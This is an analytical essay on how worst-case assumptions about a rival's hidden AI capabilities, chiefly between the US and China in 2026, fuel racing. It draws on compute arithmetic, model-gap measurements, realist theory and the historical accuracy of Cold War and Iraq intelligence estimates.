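# Worst-case assumptions about rivals' hidden AI capabilities and how they drive racing

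## What is known and unknown about a rival's AI progress

A worst-case assumption about a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) means planning on the most dangerous capability that the evidence does not rule out, instead of the most likely one. Governments and AI companies make such assumptions because a rival can hide its models, chips and methods. The hidden capabilities may be large or may not exist, and outsiders have to decide how fast to build and how much time to spend on safety before they know which is true. Most of the present debate concerns the United States and China.

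In the summer of 2026 both governments had to guess about the same American model, Anthropic's Mythos, which was unusually good at attacking computer systems. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version with guardrails against such use. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* traced the order partly to a suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, but Semafor could not establish which group, or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). David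 Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead attributed the order to a warning that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

By August, officials in Beijing were also guessing about a rival's model, Anthropic's Mythos, which the company did not let anyone in China use. They saw it as a potential offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.

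### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities are at or near the highest that any developer has reached. It consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs well. To make one, a developer needs specialized chips, electricity to run them, training data, methods, and people who know how to combine them.

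Chips and power are the easiest of these for outsiders to see. Companies report chip sales, customs offices record imports, and large data centers are hard to hide from satellites. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smuggled and domestically made chips are harder to count, so estimates of China's total differ.

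From a chip count analysts can work out roughly how large a model a developer could train. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. Since developers use many kinds of chip, analysts first convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), one H100e being the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. That chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. The rest is multiplication:

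training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of full speed achieved × seconds of training

A developer that runs 100,000 H100e for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of full speed performs about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. An outsider who knows the number of chips still has to guess how long they ran, at what fraction of full speed, and whether the developer used them for one big run, many small experiments or serving customers.

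Data and methods are much harder to see, even when a developer is relatively open. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, from closed models such as Claude and GPT, which people can reach only through the developer's own service. But open weights do not show how the developer made them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can track a company's staff through hiring and the author lists of papers, but they learn little from either about work the company has decided not to publish.

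A released model is the best evidence of a rival's progress. Outside testers can inspect the weights of an open-weight model and can at least query a closed one. They cannot test a model that its developer has trained, and may use internally, but has not released.

### Present capability, future capability and intentions

Opinion about a rival's present capability can change a great deal once someone measures it. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Three days later the British and American government institutes that test AI models published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Their tests included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn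 a given software flaw into a complete working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The institutes tested only hacking, so the analysts may still have been right about general ability, but anyone who took the excitement as a sign of equal cyber power would have been badly wrong.

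Some in Washington want such tests to be routine. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the center's report. This would shorten the period of guessing after a release, but not the period before it.

Forecasts of a rival's future models can differ by many months, even among people who agree about its current ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might come to trail by up to nine months because of export controls, an immature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. How much the crackdown matters depends on how Chinese labs have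 made their progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities that its developers had extracted from American models. If that is right, the crackdown should slow them, and a lab that advances mainly by copying is also unlikely to have a secret model far ahead of the ones it copies. Neither conclusion follows if Chinese labs have relied more on their own methods.

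The pace of the whole field is also uncertain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. He takes this as a reason to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If progress has sped up this much, a three-month lead is a bigger advantage than it was a year or two ago, and a forecaster who extends the old trend will underestimate the leader.

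Analysts can't determine a rival's intentions from chip counts or benchmarks. A model that can find flaws in a browser, for example, could help an engineer fix them or a spy exploit them. Rivals may also have different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy priorities. An American planner who assumes that every Chinese lab is trying to build the single most powerful model may therefore misjudge their goals, even with an accurate chip count.

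### Best estimates, upper bounds and worst cases

People easily confuse best estimates with upper bounds. A best estimate is the value an analyst thinks most likely. For the developer with 100,000 H100e, the best estimate of training compute is the 3.5 × 10^26 operations above, if developers typically get 40% of full speed out of their chips. An upper bound is a value that the truth cannot exceed as long as certain premises hold. Those chips could perform at most 8.6 × 10^26 operations if they ran at full speed for the whole 100 days. Where no such physical limit exists, analysts often give a bound with a stated confidence, such as a figure they think the truth has a 95% chance of staying below.

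A planner who works from the worst case drops any assumption about a rival developer that the evidence does not establish. The developer might have covert compute, meaning chips in use that outsiders have not located or have not attributed to it. It might also have found a method that gets twice as much out of every operation, and it might intend an attack. The planner assumes all three, even though each might be improbable and the combination even more so.

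In an estimate of a rival's lag, the low end of the range is the dangerous one. CNAS, in Huxiu's translation, puts China 3 to 12 months behind the United States. Someone planning on a best estimate would pick a figure inside that range, and someone more cautious would take 3 months. A worst-case planner could assume no lag at all, reasoning that nobody outside China can rule out a strong unreleased model. If new evidence cut the probability of a hidden Chinese model at the American level from 5% to 1%, an average over the possible lags would shift slightly, but the worst-case plan would not change, because such a model would still be possible.

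### Racing and the security dilemma

Racing means developing AI faster, or cutting safety work, because of what a rival has or may have. A company that speeds up because chips have become cheaper is therefore not racing, but one that speeds up because it thinks a rival may have a stronger model is racing, even if that model does not exist.

Beliefs about the rival also limit how far people are willing to slow down. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Amodei (2026) rejected a full stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", while conceding that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field. Lifland (2026) went further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and would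 pause AI research as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland would resume, "as slowly as possible without losing to China", only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless.

Under that fallback rule, a government has less time for safety work when it believes its lead is smaller. If it thinks it is three months ahead, it has about three months for that work. If it assumes China has a hidden model that is just as capable as its own, it has no time, whether or not that model exists. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary.

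Political scientists call the wider problem a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond, even if neither side wants a conflict. The American order on Mythos was a defensive step to keep a dangerous tool out of foreign hands, but a closed and powerful American model is just what worried officials in Beijing. Zafar (2026) reports in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* that Chinese officials met Alibaba and ByteDance in July about locking down access to China's own models. That would also be a defensive step, and it would deprive American analysts of their best evidence about Chinese progress. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

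### The gap between released models at the end of 2026

The best Chinese models mostly have open weights and the best American ones are closed, so the lag of open models behind closed ones roughly measures the gap between the two countries. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

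These figures depend a good deal on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, but the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Moonshot had already offered the model to users in October, so the lag from public release to public release was at most 60 days. Earlier Chinese models were further behind at release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and DeepSeek R1, which set off claims about hidden Chinese chips in January 2025, was 130 days behind. The gap seems to be narrowing, though three releases are limited evidence of a trend. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also warn against judging models of different years by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

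In cybersecurity the gap is probably wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out after Epoch's analysis. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two models roughly tied on three simulated networks, about four months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while openly available cyber capability had risen. The danger can therefore grow even when the gap is steady. Bogaart and colleagues described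 a test in which GLM-5.3, which is months behind the frontier, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

All these comparisons cover only released models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An unreleased American model would make the real gap longer than the measured one, and an unreleased Chinese model would make it shorter, so the published figures are neither an upper nor a lower bound on the gap.

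Governments still act on their guesses. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions if American developers found that someone had stolen their intellectual property. China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in return, and officials in Beijing began drafting possible sanctions against American AI companies, according to InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg report. Trump, who was considering further controls on AI, told reporters that he did not want to restrict American companies and suddenly find the country second to China.

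Officials are uncertain how far a rival has progressed, so they make an estimate and use it to decide what to build, restrict or speed up. The rival sees the decision, but usually not the estimate behind it, and responds. The officials then treat that response as evidence of what the rival has or wants, and make a new estimate.

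## Planning against what a rival could do rather than what it intends

Many military planners follow the rule of preparing for what an adversary can do, whatever they think it wants to do. A government applies this rule to AI when it assumes that a rival has a powerful hidden model and would use it.

The political scientist J. David Singer put the relation between capability and intention into a formula in 1958, in a paper about disarmament:

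threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the version of threat assessment that defense analysts still use back to Singer's paper. Because Singer multiplied capability by intent, the perceived threat disappears if either falls to zero. Britain's nuclear weapons could destroy American cities, but Americans do not fear them because they see no hostile intent. Greenhough observes that the Soviet threat ended this way, through the fall of the Soviet Union rather than disarmament.

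Someone who plans on capabilities alone is in effect assuming that the rival's intent is as hostile as possible. Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent to estimate threat. Suppose a rival has a capability of 100, and analysts put its intent at 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula then gives a threat of 2. A planner who considers only capabilities in effect sets intent to 1 and gets 100, the same as for an equally armed state that has already decided to attack.

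### The case for ignoring intentions

The main defense of this practice comes from realism, a school of international relations which holds that states compete for security because no higher authority protects them. *Dueling Realisms* (Brooks, 1997) quotes John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, as writing that "intentions are impossible to divine with 100 percent certainty". Mearsheimer added that intentions can turn from benign to malign overnight.

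Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, examined the ways a state might work out what another is planning and found none reliable. Rosato summarized the reasons in a policy brief for the journal International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove that they are peaceful. They also struggle to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, as they did at the World Disarmament Conference in 1932. A state may also hide aggressive plans, or pretend to have them to deter attack. Even perfect knowledge of a rival's present plans would not reveal what its next leaders will want. Rosato concluded that the United States and China were bound to compete fiercely if China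 completed its rise.

Capabilities seem easier to judge than intentions. A fleet or missile force takes years to build, and large forces sit in bases and have to exercise periodically, so outsiders can count them. From that count, planners know roughly the most a rival could do next year, whatever its leaders decide. The planners' own forces also take years to build, so planners who wait for a rival to turn hostile may start too late.

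The consequences of error also seemed to favor caution. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff describes how American intelligence analysts in the Cold War leaned toward the worst plausible case. They thought an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance".

### Possibility and probability

Brooks pointed out that some realists, such as Kenneth Waltz and Mearsheimer, assume that states respond to the mere possibility of attack, while others, such as Robert Gilpin, assume that states weigh its probability. The difference matters when a precaution is expensive. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100. A state that weighs probability takes it only if it thinks the chance of the loss is above 10%, while a state that responds to possibility takes it whenever the chance is above zero.

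If the loss would be 100,000, the state that plans on probability also acts at any chance above 0.01%, so it will usually do the same thing as the state that plans for the worst case. This is why worst-case planning can look like common sense when the stakes are catastrophic. But the calculation holds only if the precaution does no harm of its own. Racing to build AI may do such harm, because a developer that cuts safety work to keep up with a rival adds its own risk of catastrophe.

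Brooks also disputed the claim that the lack of a world government forces states to plan for the worst case. The lack of a world government makes attack possible, but the likelihood of an attack also depends on factors such as technology, geography and whether conquest is worthwhile. Waltz and Mearsheimer must also assume that states are very fearful to conclude that they will constantly prepare for attack. Brooks left open whether that assumption is accurate, but argued that most of what Waltz's theory explains depends on it.

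A state that behaves as Waltz and Mearsheimer assume comes close to following the maxmin rule, choosing the action whose worst expected outcome is best. It puts short-term military security ahead of economic growth whenever they conflict, even though growth would pay for its forces later. It is also more inclined to attack a rising power early than a state that weighs probabilities, which would weigh the losses from such a war against the chance that the rising power never becomes aggressive.

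*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar danger with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of valuable work at least as well as people. In one chapter, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. But Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government could attack a rival's AI program because it fears that AGI would make such a strike possible, even if it would not.

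### How analysts and leaders judged intentions

In practice, analysts who counted weapons also let views about intentions into their estimates. In April 1950 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, but judged that these would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. All the military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Two months later, under pressure, the CIA abandoned its judgment, which Garthoff calls sensible. In the same period analysts produced worst-case estimates of the Soviet ability to attack, usually for a date one and a half to two years away. As time passed, they moved the date later, so it stayed just as far off.

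Garthoff mainly criticizes analysts for treating Soviet forces and aims as fixed facts to be discovered. They almost never considered that Soviet leaders might be reacting to the United States, including American preparations for the threat the analysts described. Garthoff thinks this was partly because the analysts saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive. In December 1980 the heads of the American military intelligence services wrote that Soviet leaders were now confident that the military balance had shifted in the Soviet Union's favor. The next year Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies.

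Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the dilemma gets worse when a government doesn't realize that the weapons it holds for defense frighten others, and so takes a rival's defensive response as a sign of aggression. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had described a similar cycle of action and reaction in a 1967 speech.

Assuming the worst can also make analysts slow to notice that a rival has become less dangerous. In a joint estimate of December 1988, the American agencies wrote that they lacked compelling evidence of fundamental change in the Soviet approach to war, and that it was prudent to wait and see. Less than a week later, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Preparing for the worst case may also be ineffective or harmful if the real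 threat is smaller, according to *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), which revisits a list of ten fallacies that Garthoff published in 1978.

Leaders often judged rivals' intentions differently from their intelligence agencies. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports covering British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. The agencies inferred intentions mainly from arsenals, which they were most expert at counting. Presidents and ministers relied more on dramatic events and on their impressions of the people they met. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, trusted Hitler's personal assurances until Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev were critical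 in changing his view of Soviet aims. Leaders therefore did not always assume the worst, although Mearsheimer thinks they must.

The British case doesn't clearly favor either approach. Chamberlain's mistake supports the realists' distrust of judgments about intentions. But the British chiefs of staff, judging by the growth of German forces, estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. War broke out in September 1939. They had assumed that Hitler would wait until his forces were strong enough, so their forecast still depended on a guess about his intentions. The British military attaché in Berlin also reasoned from military readiness, but in November 1938 he correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939.

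Yarhi-Milo found circular reasoning in the American estimates too. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then used those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions. An analyst of Chinese AI could make the same mistake by assuming that China must have hidden chips because it is racing, then citing the hidden chips as proof that it is racing.

Some scholars think states can learn about each other's motives from costly actions, such as a large arms reduction, because an aggressor would be less willing to take them. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd had argued this before they and colleagues responded to Rosato's article in *Correspondence* (2015). Yarhi-Milo's evidence suggests that such actions persuade only some observers. Gorbachev's concessions were very costly, but Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, never changed his mind about Soviet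 intentions while in office.

### How worst cases compound

An estimate of a rival's AI capability usually combines several factors, and cautious assumptions about each one can produce an extreme overall estimate. For example, the formula for training compute multiplies four factors, and an analyst estimating how good the resulting model could be also needs a fifth, the efficiency of the rival's methods.

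Suppose the analyst is unsure about all five factors and gives each a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and a 90th percentile, which the true value has a 90% chance of staying below. Suppose also that each 90th percentile is twice the median. A cautious analyst might use the 90th percentile for every factor, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times the median for the product.

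Each of the five values is a 90th percentile, but their product is much more extreme. If the factors are independent, the chance that all five exceed their upper values is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Usually some factors turn out high and others low, so they partly cancel out.

The true 90th percentile is easy to calculate if each factor is lognormally distributed, which means that its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. When independent normal quantities are added, their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, grows only with the square root of their number:

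standard deviation of the logarithm of each factor = ln 2 / 1.28 = 0.54

standard deviation of the logarithm of the product = 0.54 × √5 = 1.21

90th percentile of the product = e^(1.28 × 1.21) = 4.7 times the median

(The 1.28 is the number of standard deviations between the median and the 90th percentile of a normal distribution.) The analyst's figure of 32 is almost seven times the actual 90th percentile. The product exceeds 32 about once in 500 cases. This is still far more often than one in 100,000, because one very high factor can make up for others that are closer to their medians.

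The 90th percentile is higher if the factors rise and fall together. If the logarithms of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 15 times the median, and if they are perfectly correlated, it is the full 32 times. A secret state program might well have more chips, longer runs and better engineers all at once, so the analyst shouldn't assume the factors are independent. Real factors also aren't exactly lognormal, since a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its full speed.

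In 1982, CIA analysts noticed that their projections for individual Soviet weapons programs could each be reasonable and still add up to more than the Soviet Union actually bought, a total that would have required an unlikely leap in spending. Even the "low" projections added up to too much. This error came from the way analysts combined their estimates, whereas a main cause of the "missile gap", the false alarm about Soviet missiles around 1960, had been a lack of evidence.

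By 1986 the analysts had a remedy, which was to run thousands of Monte Carlo simulations. Each one draws a random value for every uncertain quantity and calculates the total, and together the results show which totals are likely. The head of Soviet analysis at the CIA proposed a footnote about the problem for that year's joint estimate. According to Garthoff, the proposal failed and the overestimates continued.

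### Why the rule fits AI awkwardly

Planning against what a rival could do works best for things that outsiders can count and that take years to build. Chips and data centers fit that description, but a model's capability also depends on software, and there is no known limit to how much performance better methods could get from the same chips. A guess about a rival's secret methods may be no more reliable than a guess about its intentions. If intelligence agencies still prefer the evidence they are best at collecting, they will probably count chips and infer the rest.

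A rival can also acquire AI capability much faster than a fleet. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have the finished model without training it, though they would still need chips to run it on a large scale. This is why the suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Anthropic's Mythos was so serious. The possibility of theft weakens the claim that counting a rival's equipment shows the most it could do next year. It also gives planners a good reason for caution, because they may get no warning.

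Even a developer may not know what its own model can do, because the model learns its abilities in training and the developer has to test it to find out what they are. Users may later discover abilities that the tests missed. Rosato's argument assumes that a state at least knows its own intentions, but the owner of an untested model may not know its capabilities, which would leave no such knowledge for a spy to steal. Worst-case planners can always suppose that such a model is dangerous, and the owner could not honestly rule that out.

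In her chapter of the AGI collection, Sarah Kreps sees a long period of this kind of uncertainty as the main danger, because states could misjudge what their rivals have. She suggests that faster and more open development might therefore be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage disagrees, because competitive pressure already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

Military and civilian AI are also hard to tell apart. Jervis argued that states can escape much of the security dilemma when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a state that only wants security can then arm without alarming others. The same data center, and perhaps the same model, can serve both office workers and an army. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the AGI collection, conclude that inspectors could not enforce ordinary arms control without extensive access to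 a state's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware or giving it watermarks that others can verify.

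## How accurate past estimates of hidden weapons programmes were

Governments have declassified many of their old estimates of hidden weapons programmes, so historians can compare them with what the rival actually had. The seven cases below are all American estimates, five about the Soviet Union and two about Iraq. Four were too high and three were too low. Two of the seven concern intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

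| Case | Forecast | Later count | Main source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest | August 29, 1949 | Analysts trusted old surveys of Soviet uranium |
| Soviet heavy bombers (1956) | 700 by mid-1959 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | Analysts inferred output from an air show, a factory's size and assumed Soviet needs |
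| Soviet ICBMs (early 1960) | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | 4 | Analysts expected wide deployment of a missile that the Soviets had decided to skip |
| Soviet ICBMs (1962–1971) | On average, two-thirds of the later number | 570 by mid-1967, about 1,450 in 1971 | Officials thought the Soviets wanted only a small force |
| Soviet Backfire bombers (Team B, 1976) | About 500 by early 1984 | About 235 | A panel of like-minded outsiders assumed a maximum effort |
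| Iraq's nuclear program (before 1991) | Two known sites | More than 20 sites | Iraq hid the work and used a method that analysts thought obsolete |
| Iraq's weapons (2002) | Chemical and biological weapons, and a revived nuclear program | No stockpiles and no revived program | Analysts relied on old evidence and unreliable informants |

### A worst case that was not bad enough

In 1946 American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that their forecasts became more precise but less accurate over the next three years. By the summer of 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date. The declassified memorandum *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible". The analysts repeated the 1953 forecast five days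 before the Soviet test in 1949. According to the National Security Archive, they repeated it again after the test, three days before President Truman announced that the test had taken place.

The analysts had also calculated a worst case in June 1947. They assumed that the Soviet project would advance from then on as fast as the American one had, and concluded that January 1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four months before that.

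Their confidence came from the Soviet Union's apparent shortage of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up foreign sources of rich ore and restricted exports of equipment for processing it, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore of its own. But an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviets. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Such calcium helps to separate uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons could produce up to 60 tons of uranium.

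The analysts saw that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the idea because they estimated that the Soviets had too little uranium to run them. In fact, Soviet miners were already digging usable low-grade ore in the Urals. Steury adds that the American wartime project was a poor guide to how fast the Soviets could build a bomb, since the Soviets had help from spies and German scientists and already knew that a bomb would work.

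An upper bound on a rival's progress is only as reliable as the premises behind it. For example, the argument that China cannot have trained a certain model because it lacks the chips depends on an accurate estimate of China's chip supply.

### Bombers and missiles that never appeared

By the mid-1950s analysts were overestimating Soviet weapons programmes rather than underestimating them. In July 1955 American attachés at an air display in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range jet bomber, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* attributes the count to a Soviet deception in which apparently the same ten aircraft flew past in different formations. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, notes that nobody has confirmed this theory.

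Air Force analysts relied on more than the air show. They worked out the factory's floor space from German wartime photographs, assumed it ran two shifts with rising efficiency, and expected the Soviets to open a second factory. They believed Soviet leaders wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, and they readily accepted evidence that fitted that number. Yarhi-Milo found the same circular reasoning in later estimates.

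In March 1956 the American agencies jointly forecast that the Soviets would have 400 Bisons and 300 propeller-driven Bear heavy bombers by mid-1959. They admitted in the foreword that their evidence was incomplete, that they had relied partly on how Soviet leaders might see their own needs, and that they could not be confident of the result. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. The agencies did worse on in-flight refuelling tankers. Garthoff reports that in 1954 they forecast 850 by 1959, and that the Soviets never acquired more than about 70.

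CIA economists found the mistake by reading the numbers painted on the Bisons' tails. The Air Force thought the factory built the planes in batches of ten, but the economists saw only numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and so on, which suggested batches of five. The Air Force replied that they had seen too few planes to be sure. But if the batches had ten planes and observers were equally likely to see any of them, the chance that ten sightings would all fall in the first half of a batch would be (1/2)^10, or about one in 1,000. Even a small sample can therefore be strong evidence that something does not exist, if observers would probably have seen it.

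The agencies dropped the large bomber forecasts after the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Kaplan writes that Air Force analysts essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the new fear by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June.

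There were signs that Khrushchev was bluffing. An expert panel had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by the summer of 1959 and learned of only 25. There had also been a long pause in testing. The Air Force thought this meant the missile worked and was already going into service, while the CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought it meant technical trouble. CIA analysts also calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and could find no trace of them. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range itself. But American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, where missiles could have been hidden.

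In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. One reason he gave was that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators demanded to know why the method had changed. The CIA director, Allen Dulles, answered that the agency had better evidence of Soviet plans. The new estimate of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was still 35 to 50 times too high.

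The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights combined. The next spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev's missile force hardly existed. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. They cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The true figure was four, because the Soviets had found their first ICBM too cumbersome and were waiting for a better one.

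### How estimates swung back

After this embarrassment, American officials began to underestimate Soviet forces. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 of their long-range forecasts with what the Soviets later deployed. He took the forecasts from the annual reports in which defense secretaries justified their budgets to Congress, starting in 1962. Most of the forecasts gave a range. The low end never exceeded the real number, the middle exceeded it only twice and the high end only nine times.

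Wohlstetter thought the public failure of overestimating the missile gap had encouraged analysts to underestimate Soviet forces afterward. Many American strategists also believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack by threatening cities, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. The Soviet force was about that size in 1964 and 1965. McNamara, the defense secretary, said in April 1965 that he saw no sign that the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's. Between October 1966 and October 1967, the Soviets went from 340 operational launchers to 720. Officials then made another mistaken forecast, that the growth would slow.

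Wohlstetter was attacking a popular theory of the arms race, in which the United States always assumed the worst, built too much and forced the Soviets to follow. He also doubted that an overestimate must cause a build-up. McNamara had argued against a large missile defense because the Soviets could easily build enough missiles to overwhelm it, so a big threat can make a response look pointless. The 51 forecasts refute the claim that officials always guessed high, but they are weaker evidence than 51 independent forecasts would be. Many covered the same weapons and overlapping years, so one mistaken belief, that the Soviets would soon stop building, could have made dozens of them wrong.

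Albert Wohlstetter's articles fueled a national debate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. In 1976 the CIA let panels of outsiders, known as Team B, challenge its estimates using the same secret evidence. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, thought the agency had been far too complacent. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as they had.

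The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* endorsed outside review and accepted some of Team B's criticisms, especially on technical points. But it found that the panel on objectives represented only one segment of opinion and spent much of its effort attacking much older estimates. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the exercise for exposing habits such as mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. This habit helps explain the low missile forecasts of the 1960s. So Team B could be right about why the CIA had erred and still make a bad forecast itself.

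Estimates of Iraq's weapons programmes swung in the same way. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. United Nations inspectors later found more than 20. Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then mostly abandoned. Analysts had not expected anyone to revive it.

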